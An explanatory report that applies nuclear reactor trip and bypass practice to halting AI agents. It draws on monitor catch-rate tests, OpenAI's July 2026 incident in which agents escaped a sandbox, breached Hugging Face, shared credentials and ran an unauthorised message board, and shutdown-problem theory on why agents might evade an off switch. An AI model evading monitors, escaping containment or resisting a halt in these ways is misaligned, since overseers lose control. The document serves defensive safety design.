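The two-out-of-four system is now about 125 times more likely to miss a danger. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so a fifth channel would make no noticeable difference. Reducing the shared portion from 5% to 1% would cut the probability of a missed trip to about 0.0001. The same effect explains why common causes account for nearly all of the estimated failure probability in the reactor studies.

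*Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* (Wood, Muhlheim and colleagues, 2013) includes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket among its cases. The rocket's main and backup guidance units ran the same software, which could not handle one unexpectedly large number, and both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other. Each unit stopped because it detected an error, as its designers intended, but a rocket in flight has no safe state without guidance.

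### Monitors that miss the same things

For monitors that use one language model, a shared portion of 5% is probably far too optimistic. Scribner reports that Anthropic's monitoring faced 40 specially designed attacks, each tried ten times. It caught 8 of them every time, 12 only sometimes, and 20 never. The average catch rate per trial was therefore between 23% and 47%. If the trials had been independent, only about three attacks would have escaped all ten times, even at the lower rate. Having several copies of that monitor vote would have helped little against the 20 attacks it never caught.

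Scribner's figures may not be typical. They probably come from a harder test, since Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives catch rates of 91%, 98% and 100% on three other sets of test attacks.

Changing how a monitor works does not necessarily remove its blind spots. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. In the April report, the later version of the monitor resisted more of the researcher's medium-effort strategies, scoring 7.5 out of 10 compared with 5 for the earlier version. But both versions caught roughly 0% of attacks using the best strategy. The researcher had worked mostly against the earlier version, so the weakness carried over. Both versions also scored more than 20 percentage points lower on the hard test set when a long harmless transcript came first.

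Models from one developer probably share much of their training data and many training methods, and later models often inherit behaviours from earlier ones. In February, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.5 as the main monitor and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to filter its flags and summarise the remaining transcripts. The agents they monitored were also Claude models. If one of these models missed misconduct in a transcript, the others might well miss it too.

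Monitors can also rely on the same source of information. Many read an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before acting. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this text does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in it. If a model did learn this, every monitor that relied on the text would get worse at the same time.

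None of these tests compared monitors from different companies, so they do not show how much a mixture would help. The reactor rules suggest measuring different quantities as well as using different models. For example, an operator could combine a language model that reads transcripts with fixed limits on network traffic and spending. An agent that wrote a persuasive explanation for sending out 500 gigabytes of data might fool the language model but would still exceed the traffic limit.

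Current monitors fall far short of nuclear practice. NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide for reactor designers, quotes an engineering standard that requires designers to address common-cause failures that could defeat a safety function. It also says the same input signals must always produce the same output. The monitor that caught 12 attacks in some trials and missed them in others would not meet that requirement.

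### From an alert to a stop

OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its monitors look for signs such as deception, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of a severe page that the alert is false.

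This rule rightly makes a pause the default when staff are uncertain. The old practice was more permissive. On 27 June, a security tool correctly detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop. The new rule might have changed that decision, since an alert is not false merely because staff know which evaluation caused it. But the pause still depends on people accepting, under pressure, that an alert they can explain may not be false.

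The procedure can take an hour from detection to pause. An agent performing five actions a second could complete 18,000 in that time, and an attack that took minutes would be over before anyone had to decide whether to pause the agent. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time. But OpenAI improved a monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident, so the claim deserves some caution.

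OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The requirement would work as a permit only if a run could not continue without its monitor. OpenAI is also building a way to terminate evaluations automatically if paged staff do not respond soon, and it eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. It told two members of Congress in a letter of 2 September 2026 that engineers were working on this, but The Next Web (2026) noted that people still controlled the process.

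Anthropic already has an automatic stop for a narrower purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors evaluations for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automatic stopping is easier to justify during evaluations because a false trip ends only one test run and no customer is waiting for the result.

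### What false trips cost

The direct effect of a false halt is lost work. If a false alarm pauses a training run on 10,000 chips for half an hour, and each chip costs $3 an hour, the company loses $15,000 of computing time. That is small compared with the cost of a serious incident, so a developer can justify pausing training on fairly weak evidence. False halts are a bigger problem for the invoice agent, because a thousand a day might leave staff with a thousand payments to look up and suppliers waiting for their money.

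Frequent alarms also make people pay less attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The company's February report found that users' reviews were weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It suggests that users had grown careless because almost none of their reviews turned up anything malicious.

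Specialists make similar mistakes. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

After enough false trips, managers will want to raise the threshold, exempt important customers or switch the monitor off during busy periods. Each exemption may be sensible on its own, but together they can leave the monitor covering only the agents nobody considers important. An operator can prepare for this pressure by setting a limit on false trips in advance, such as one per agent per year. If the monitor exceeds the limit, engineers have to improve it or narrow its scope, so the decision isn't left to whoever is on duty during an outage.

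Outsiders can also cause false trips deliberately. Suppose a fraudster sends the company an invoice containing text that resembles an instruction to steal passwords. The agent ignores the text, but the monitor flags it and halts the agent. If one flag stops every agent, a single email can stop the accounts department from working. Burglars have long used a similar trick, setting off an alarm night after night until the owner stops responding.

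Designers can make the trick harder by basing the trigger on what the agent does rather than what it reads. They can also have the system set aside the suspicious invoice and let the agent continue with the others. A monitor that ignored incoming text would lose useful context, though, because a payment may look suspicious only when compared with the message that prompted it.

### Stopping one action or everything

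A halt that stops more runs needs stronger evidence. The monitor in the worked example raises about 1,008 flags a day, or one every 86 seconds, so the company's agents would hardly run at all if each flag stopped all of them. If a flag stopped only the run that caused it, the company would lose one run in 1,000, which many businesses could accept.

| Evidence | Response | Cost if the alarm is false |
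|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags an action | Hold the action while a different monitor or a person checks it | A short delay |
| Two different kinds of monitor agree, or the agent uses a fake password | End the run and revoke its credentials | One run's work |
| Unusually many runs raise flags in the same hour | Pause all agents that use the same model or do the same task | Hours of work across the company |
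| The gate is absent or altered | Stop every agent that depends on it | All work until staff restore the gate |

Counting flags across runs can reveal agents acting together, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The monitor would normally raise about 42 flags an hour. If harmless runs set it off independently, the count would almost never reach 80 by chance, so the operator could set the wider trip at that level. A faulty update to the monitor might also push the count past 80, but that fault would justify a halt too.

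Some AI systems can already be halted in part. Scribner describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. OpenAI is developing tools to stop evaluations by agent, task or type of work. It is also developing severity thresholds that determine whether to contain a problem immediately, correct it during training or wait until the next run. Many nuclear plants also have a milder step than a trip, in which interlocks prevent operators from withdrawing control rods further when power is too high but still below the trip setpoint.

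A mild response is also risky because it leaves the agent running. OpenAI found that the longer its models worked on the July evaluation, the more likely they were to probe the test environment and join the other agents' unauthorised message board. The operator should therefore end a run after a set number of blocked actions, perhaps three. Anthropic's evaluation classifier is stricter and ends the task at the first flag.

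Graded responses also depend on a working component that can distinguish a minor problem from a serious one. If the invoice agent's gate is missing, nothing can check whether the next payment is harmless, so the agent should stop immediately.

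## Testing the halt and controlling who may bypass it

A missing gate should stop the invoice agent, but an engineer will sometimes need to remove the gate to update it or to check that the halt works. Industrial plants have the same need. Elliott's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* lists start-up, maintenance, testing and the replacement of faulty instruments among the reasons for a bypass. If a plant has no authorised bypass, its staff will probably improvise one, such as a wire clipped across a contact, and the next shift may not know it is there.

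### How nuclear rules contain a bypass

US reactors follow IEEE 603, an engineering standard for nuclear safety systems. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) explains how the regulator's reviewers apply it. In a four-channel system where any two channels can shut down, or "trip", the reactor, a technician can take a channel out of service in two ways. Bypassing the channel removes its vote, so two of the other three must agree to shut the reactor down. Placing it in trip counts it as a permanent vote for shutdown, so only one of the other three needs to trip.

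The table uses the error rates from the earlier voting example, in which each channel independently has a 0.01 chance of missing a danger and a 0.01 chance of a false alarm.

| State of the four channels | Votes needed | Missed trip | False trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in service | 2 of 4 | 0.000004 | 0.0006 |
| One bypassed | 2 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| One placed in trip | 1 of 3 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
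| Two bypassed | 2 of 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Three bypassed | The system cannot trip | 1 | 0 |

Bypassing one channel makes a missed trip 75 times more likely, but the system is still much safer than a single channel. With two channels bypassed, it is more likely to miss a trip than a single channel, because both remaining channels have to work. Plants therefore normally bypass one channel at a time, and criterion 21 requires the remaining channels to provide enough redundancy. Under NRC guidance, a computer-based system that detects a failed instrument should automatically place that instrument's channel in trip, unless an operator has already bypassed it.

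A technician also needs the control-room operator's permission to reach the bypass controls, and the cabinets typically have locks and alarms. The same precautions apply to changing setpoints, because raising a setpoint far enough disables a trip just as a bypass does.

Everyone in the control room must also be able to see the bypass. An NRC rule requires "automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems". The rule was a response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators for the first eight minutes. NRC's *Task I.D* suggested that such a display could help prevent errors such as leaving valves in the wrong position after maintenance or testing. But displays can fail too. In December 1992 the alarm panel at Salem Unit 2 stopped updating, and the operators did not notice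 for 90 minutes. Showing the time of the last update would make such a failure easier to notice.

A plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence, also restrict how long a channel may stay out of service, usually to hours or a few days. For industrial safety systems generally, the consultancy Kenexis advises basing the maximum on the repair time or test interval assumed in the reliability calculation. Suppose the invoice agent's halt fails once in 1,000 demands, and engineers bypass it for eight hours a year while the agent keeps working. The agent is unprotected about 0.09% of the time, which nearly doubles the 0.1% chance that it fails to halt when it should. If somebody forgets to remove the bypass for a month, the chance rises to about 8%.

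Some bypasses have to end automatically. Operators block certain trips at low power because those trips would prevent the reactor from starting. Once the plant leaves low power, the protection must return without operator action. The masks on the LHC's permit inputs similarly lapse when the beam becomes stronger.

An operator could apply all of this to the invoice agent. A bypass would need approval from a named person outside the team doing the upgrade, work only with test accounts, appear on the accounts department's screens and expire after two hours. The agent must not be able to reach the bypass control. For reactors, the NRC says one acceptable way to block electronic access to safety systems is a hardware device that lets data flow in only one direction.

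### Chernobyl and Triton

On the night of 25 April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were preparing to test whether a turbine that had lost its steam would keep spinning long enough to power cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They had isolated the emergency core cooling system. They also blocked the signal that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped, so that they could repeat the test if it failed.

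The International Atomic Energy Agency's first account, in 1986, mostly blamed the operators for the accident. Its revised account of 1992, known as INSAG-7, put much more weight on the reactor's design. It found that the plant's procedures allowed staff to block the turbine trip at low power, so that bypass was authorised, although it had first seemed to be a violation. INSAG-7 still criticised the operators, and treated the long period without emergency cooling as a sign of a poor safety culture.

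The most important limit, the minimum number of control rods in the core, had no automatic trip. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods to keep the reactor running at low power, leaving fewer in the core than the rules required. INSAG-7 faulted the designers for leaving this limit to operators who had no convenient way of checking it. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods began to enter from the top, and the graphite section below each one pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor.

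If the turbine trip had been active, it would have inserted the same rods about 36 seconds earlier, so it might not have saved the plant. The test had put the reactor in an unusual state in which the shutdown system itself was dangerous. Soviet engineers had measured the effect at another reactor in 1983, but the remedies they discussed had not been applied at Chernobyl. Designers should therefore test a halt in the conditions that a bypass or experiment will produce, as well as in normal operation.

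In the Triton intrusion of 2017, attackers gained unauthorised access to the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut down the process when it becomes dangerous. In August, the attackers' interference caused some of the controllers to detect an internal fault and enter their safe state, which shut down the plant. The investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. The security company FireEye published an account of it in December and concluded that the attackers had probably not meant to stop the plant.

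In this incident, tampering with a safety component halted the system it protected, but only because the attackers made a mistake. If their changes had not caused a fault, the controllers might have appeared to work normally while giving no protection.

### AI tests with safeguards switched off

AI developers have their own reasons to bypass safety components. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had left off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity because they would have hidden what the models could do. The main protection left was the sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the models off the internet.

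The models also ran without the instructions and software they have in OpenAI's products. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around such a test, and found that adding the production ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce that tendency more than 100-fold. The test setup therefore removed one barrier and made an attack on the remaining barrier far more likely. A risk estimate that assumed the usual rate of attacks would have been far too low.

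Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. According to the Anadolu news agency, the evaluations were misconfigured, the earliest dated from April, and the models had breached three organisations.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were simulated, so no real company was at risk.

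| Test | Safeguard missing | Who authorised its absence | What would have halted the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber evaluation | Classifiers that block high-risk activity | OpenAI, to measure full capability | Only staff, who blocked the evaluation on 20 July |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Correct configuration of the test | Nobody | Apparently nothing, since the company found the breaches later |
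| UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra | OpenAI's cyber classifiers | Presumably OpenAI, which controls them | Nothing stopped the completed attacks, but the targets were simulated |

The institute's arrangement was the safest of the three because the harmful action had no real target. When a simulation would be too unrealistic, a developer can bypass the classifiers and make the test halt if its sandbox fails. For example, a small program inside the sandbox could try to reach an outside address every ten seconds, and the run would end if the program succeeded or stopped reporting. The program would need to try less obvious routes too, since OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service meant to supply them with software packages.

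OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a more demanding version of this check. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they should not be able to reach. This is a good way to find security holes, but it would act as a permit only if a successful escape automatically stopped the runs that relied on the same sandbox.

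### Removing each part in turn

The operator has to remove an AI system's safety components to find out whether it halts without them. The table sets out tests of this kind for the invoice agent. The gate sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, the agent halts after three missed heartbeats, and the payment key expires after five minutes.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Start the agent without the gate | The agent does not start |
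| Remove the gate while the agent is paying invoices | The next payment fails immediately, the agent stops within 30 seconds, and the key expires within five minutes |
| Remove the program that checks the gate's fingerprint | The gate's approvals stop |
| Remove the log | The gate refuses payments that it cannot record |
| Cut the connection between the agent and the gate | Same as removing the gate |
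| Cut the connection between the gate and its rules | The gate refuses every payment |
| Corrupt the signature on an approval | The payment service rejects that payment, and the agent keeps running |
| Corrupt the signature on the gate's published fingerprint | The gate's approvals stop until an engineer resolves the mismatch |
| Delay an approval until it has expired | The payment service rejects it, although it is genuine |
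| Hold back heartbeats for 25 seconds | The agent keeps running |
| Hold back heartbeats for 35 seconds | The agent stops |
| Restore the gate while the agent is stopping | The halt continues, and the agent stays off |

As published, Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel would probably fail the third test, because its fingerprint check only raises alerts, and these would stop if the checker were removed. The last test corresponds to what reactor engineers call a seal-in, which makes a protective action run to completion once it has begun. Without one, a gate that kept crashing and recovering could leave an agent only partly stopped.

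The timing should run from the gate's last moment of operation to the last payment that the payment service accepts. The agent's own log isn't enough, because the agent may record that it stopped while a program it launched is still sending payments. Suppose the measured time is 35 seconds. The earlier calculation of the spending limit assumed 20 seconds, so the agent could now pay out €350,000 after the trip instead of €200,000. To keep the total loss below €500,000, the setpoint would have to fall from €250,000 to €100,000.

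After each test, someone should also check for copies that are still running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving one family of research models by 23 July, but it later found another version of the model in light use and shut that down on 29 July.

Testing one fault at a time can miss faults that matter only together. Under the NRC guidance, engineers must assume that any failure their tests cannot detect is already present, and then assume a random failure as well. If the payment key's expiry has never worked, the agent will still pass the removal test as long as its heartbeat check stops it. The designer can expose the fault by disabling the heartbeat check and removing the gate again. Testing all 45 pairs of ten faults takes less than four hours at five minutes per pair.

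Under the guidance, tests should also reproduce the system's real operation as closely as practical and cover both the automatic and manual circuits. If engineers have to test the chain in sections, the sections must overlap so that no connection goes unchecked. The guidance rules out disconnecting wires or fitting jumpers, temporary wires that bridge part of a circuit, for tests while the reactor is producing power. The software equivalent of a jumper is a settings file edited for a test, which an engineer may forget to change back. A built-in test mode that expires is safer. The operator should run the full test programme on an exact copy of the AI system, then repeat the main removal tests on the live system at a quiet time.

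Someone other than the gate's designers should run the tests, much as California's proposals call for independent verification of shutdown procedures. All the tests need repeating after every change to the gate, the agent or the network between them.

### Why 300,000 successful tests may not be enough

Passing every test once shows that the halt can work, but not how often it would fail. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the halt fails less than once in 100,000 demands. If the true failure probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer needs enough trials that a system with p = 1/100,000 would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

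0.99999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99999 ≈ 299,600

That is about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 474,000. Westinghouse plants together averaged about 154 unplanned trips a year during the NRC's study, so they would have needed nearly 2,000 years to reach 300,000. Software is much easier to test. At two minutes a trial, 100 copies of the invoice agent would complete the same number in just over four days.

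Reactor analysts avoid the long wait by testing parts separately and combining the results, as Eide and colleagues did. Suppose that either the agent's heartbeat check or the expiry of its payment key is enough to stop it. About 3,000 successful trials of each would show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the two fail independently, both fail together less than once in a million demands. The developer would need 6,000 trials to show this instead of 3 million.

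The saving comes from having two ways to stop. If the halt were a single chain of three parts that all had to work, their failure probabilities would add up, so each part would have to fail less than about once in 300,000 demands. Showing that would take about 900,000 failure-free trials per part, or 2.7 million in all, nine times as many as testing the whole chain would take.

Independence is also the assumption most likely to be wrong. As with the reactor's driver cards, if 1% of failures had a shared cause, such as an error in a clock that both means of stopping rely on, a joint failure would be ten times more likely than estimated. Reactor analysts can estimate the shared portion because they have years of maintenance records from many plants. AI developers have no comparable record for software gates, so any figure they choose is mostly a guess.

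Software also fails differently from hardware. A relay can wear out, but a program fails because of a design error, which usually recurs whenever the same conditions do. The NRC guidance notes that such failures don't follow the random pattern used for hardware. It accepts numerical estimates as additional evidence, but not as sole proof that a system meets its reliability rules, and it considers how the developers built the software and whether they tested it under a wide range of inputs. For the invoice agent, 300,000 repetitions of the same removal test would provide little evidence of what happens when the gate disappears during a network fault.

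The calculation is even less reliable against an attacker who adapts. Suppose a particular sequence of requests defeats the halt, and each random trial has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing it. The halt would then have a 97% chance of passing all 300,000 trials. But an attacker who finds the sequence can use it every time, so the next attack would almost certainly succeed.

Agents in separate attempts can also learn from one another. In OpenAI's July evaluations, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the agents' message board, where agents in later evaluations could use them. Some of the agents also ran on a model trained while an earlier message board was in use. Later runs did not start from the same position as the first, so counting runs as independent trials would have been meaningless.

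Evidence that the halt withstands an adapting opponent has to describe how testers searched for a bypass as well as what they found. A claim such as "five specialists and our best model spent 400 hours on the live system, with full knowledge of the design, and found no way to keep it running without its safety components" can be useful. But it can't be converted into a failure probability, and it goes out of date when a more capable model appears.

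### Deciding when to restart

Under the NRC guidance, a safety system that loses power and then recovers must not automatically move the equipment out of its safe state. An operator has to do that, following the plant's procedures. Software, by contrast, usually resumes automatically. Kubernetes restarts a program that it has killed, and Dobrin and Chmiel's circuit breaker retries a request after a waiting period. Automatic resumption is reasonable after a brief delay in one approval, but after a full halt, a person should have to authorise the restart. One decision could cover all 1,000 agents if the same failed network switch stopped them.

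OpenAI's experience in July shows that a restart can go wrong even after a serious repair. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service that supplied software packages. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the paths the agents had used. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt service, and later that day they set up a new message board. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognised the significance of the earlier board.

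Agents can also reuse what earlier agents left behind. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents using a different model found signing-key material and code that earlier activity connected with the incident had left in stored files, and used them to regain administrator access. Before a restart, responders therefore need to remove such files as well as fix the flaw that let the agents in.

The plant in the Triton case may also have restarted too soon. According to later accounts of the investigation, it had tripped earlier, in June, and restarted after staff and the manufacturer attributed the trip to an equipment fault. The attackers could then continue until the August trip. The Salem plant was also running again before anyone recognised the first breaker failure. The lack of an explanation for a trip is therefore weak evidence that the trip was false, however strong the commercial pressure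 to restart.

Before restarting the invoice agent, the operator should have evidence of four things:

- Engineers can explain why the agent stopped, and can reproduce the fault on a copy.
- The gate is the released version, every bypass is off, and the agent passes the removal tests again.
- Nothing from before the halt can act unexpectedly, including old keys, scheduled programs and files that another agent could read.
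- Staff have checked the payments that were under way.

If the cause remains unknown, the operator could restart a few agents with a low spending limit while the investigation continues. The operator would lose some business, but the limit would reduce the losses if the halt was warranted.

The person who approves the restart should not be from a department that loses money while the agent is off. Guillotine requires more administrators to relax its isolation than to tighten it, which is a useful model. OpenAI is now specifying who may approve restoration after an incident, and has made its conditions stricter. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August that work on Astra would stay paused until it had moved fully to systems that met a new security standard. That is better than a fixed pause, because two weeks can pass without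 anyone fixing the problem.

The easiest way to get a stopped system running again is to make its trigger less sensitive. Suppose a 40-second network fault halts all 1,000 invoice agents, and a manager raises the tolerance from 30 seconds to 60. The same fault will no longer stop them, but an agent that relies on heartbeats can now take 300 actions without its gate, up from 150. If the manager raises the tolerance to two minutes after a 90-second fault, the number rises to 600. Everyone remembers the false trip that prompted each change, but no one sees the added risk until the gate is actually missing.

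The operator can resist this by deciding whether to restart the agents separately from whether to change the tolerance. The agents restart with the old tolerance, and any later request to change it must include a new calculation of the possible loss and new timed removal tests. If the manager cannot wait for that, the agents can run with a lower spending limit until engineers have fixed the network.

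## Whether the AI could work around the halt, and where the reactor comparison ends

Managers press for a halt that triggers less easily because false trips cost them money. Unlike a reactor, an AI agent could also have a reason to avoid being stopped, and it might find a way to do it.

### Why an agent might avoid being stopped

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the worry with a machine sent to fetch coffee. It will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch becomes part of the errand, even if the machine has no survival instinct. Conitzer quotes Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Applied to a halt, the argument has four premises:

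1. The system pursues goals, meaning that its choices tend to bring about some outcome.
2. Being halted makes that outcome less likely.
3. The system can work out how the halt operates.
4. It can act on what it has worked out.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals, and that staying switched on could help with one and conflict with another. The invoice agent is instructed to pay suppliers and to follow the company's rules, which include stopping when told to. Predicting whether it would stop requires knowing how much weight it gives each instruction. Conitzer adds that a language model's behaviour depends on its training as well as its instructions.

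The philosopher Elliott Thornley gave the second premise a mathematical form. In his model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth 0. If the chance of a press is 50% when the agent leaves the button alone, 10% when it interferes and 90% when it tries to press, the options are worth 5, 9 and 1 on average, so the agent interferes. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers running will reliably interfere, while one that prefers being off will press the button.

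Thorstad disputes the assumption that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering, not the interference itself. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when asked. A request to stop also gives the agent information. If running is worth 10 without a disaster, and the request raises the agent's estimated probability of a disaster worth −1,000 to 5%, the expected value of running is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the agent should prefer to be off. This argument works only if the agent counts the disaster as a loss.

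Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reached a similar conclusion to Thornley's with a different argument. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, then constructed new situations in which staying on would serve most of those goals. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models apply what they have learned to similar situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that knowing what would serve most possible goals tells us little about how a particular agent will behave.

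These are good objections to the claim that any capable AI will resist shutdown. But Thorstad directs them at situations in which the AI would cause an existential catastrophe unless it is shut down. He does not expect critics to deny that some future systems will resist in some situations unless developers intervene, and anyone designing a halt has reason to worry about that weaker claim.

The last two premises depend on ability and access. Dobrin and Chmiel's gate is open source, so a model could learn how it works from its training data. A designer should assume that the agent understands the halt and focus on what the agent can do. For example, if only the gate holds the payment key, the agent cannot pay anyone even if it understands the gate.

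### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot designed to serve its owner's preferences would leave its off switch alone. The robot is uncertain whether an action would be good for the owner, and the owner has better information. The robot can act immediately and bypass the owner, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the owner allow or stop it.

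Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.98 and −20 with probability 0.02. Acting immediately is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4. An overseer who made no mistakes would allow the action if it were good and stop it if it were bad, so deferring to the overseer would be worth 9.8. If the overseer also stops a good action with probability e, deferring is worth 9.8(1 − e).

| Good actions wrongly stopped | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Better choice |
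|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.80 | 9.40 | Defer |
| 2% | 9.60 | 9.40 | Defer |
| 4% | 9.41 | 9.40 | Defer, barely |
| 5% | 9.31 | 9.40 | Act |
| 10% | 8.82 | 9.40 | Act |

The break-even point is 0.4 ÷ 9.8, or about 4%. That figure would fall to about 2% if the overseer also missed half the bad actions. False trips can therefore give even a well-meaning agent a motive for evasion.

An agent that is more confident in its actions tolerates fewer false trips. If it puts the chance of a bad outcome at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 50, deferring is better only when the overseer wrongly stops fewer than about 0.2% of good actions. This holds even if the confidence is unjustified, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

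The company monitor described earlier flags about 1,000 harmless runs a day to catch 8 dangerous ones. Halting the runs it flags is worthwhile only if preventing one dangerous run is worth more than completing about 125 harmless ones. That is probably true if the danger is theft of the model's weights, but not if it is a duplicate payment that the supplier will return.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational owner, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. For an owner who makes mistakes, they derived the robot's incentive to defer, assuming that its beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

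Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The robot should defer when Δ is positive. Here μ is the value it expects from the action, and σ² measures its uncertainty about that value. E[π′] measures how strongly the owner's permission depends on how good the action actually is. Pr(C) is the probability that the owner overrules the robot's best guess. The case for deferring to the owner rather than bypassing them is stronger when the robot is uncertain and the owner is discerning, and weaker when the owner often overrules the robot. The paper's example of an owner who should be overruled is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch.

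*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result. When the human is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But a developer can't simply maximize that uncertainty, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much makes the robot less useful, and that the effect grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Their model also treats the owner's decision as the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

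Unlike the overseer in this game, a permit can be cut off by a network fault, which stops good and bad payments alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to lightning. If a fault blocked 10% of payments at random, accepting the halt would be worth 0.9 × 9.4 = 8.46, less than the 9.4 from avoiding it. But payments can often wait. If the gate returns in an hour and the delay does almost no harm, waiting is worth nearly 9.8 because the gate can then stop the bad payments. The AI is more likely to have a motive to evade the halt when the outage is long or the work is urgent.

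An agent whose only goal is to get invoices paid has a motive to avoid the gate even if the overseer is perfect. It values every payment at 10, including the bad ones the overseer would block, so deferring is worth at most 9.8. The operator can still make avoiding the gate less attractive by ending any run in which the agent tries it. If the gate wrongly blocks 10% of good payments, complying is worth 8.82. If a failed attempt is worth 0, trying to avoid the gate is the better choice only when it succeeds more than 88% of the time.

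### Training an agent to accept a halt

Nate Soares and colleagues called an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A corrigible invoice agent would therefore report a missing gate or help to restore it, whereas a permit can only make the agent stop.

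Soares and colleagues tried to modify an agent's goals so that it would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the switch, and even a small error in its goals could make it prefer either option.

Thornley later proposed training agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in however much time it has but does not try to get more time. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested a version of this idea in small grid worlds, where an agent collected coins and could press a button that changed how long the game lasted. The trained agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each game length and chose almost randomly between lengths.

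Thorstad objects that this sacrifices useful work. If a short game yields 1 coin and a longer one 100, an agent that chooses each half the time averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. This loss matters less for the invoice agent because the operator decides how long it runs. A more serious concern is that a method tested on grid worlds may not work for a language model with hundreds of tools.

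### An AI whose goal is to be shut down

Conitzer proposes using the motive instead of suppressing it. Shutdown would be the AI's main goal, and useful work would be its second choice. He calls this a shutdown safety valve because greater ability would trigger the shutdown, just as excessive pressure opens a safety valve.

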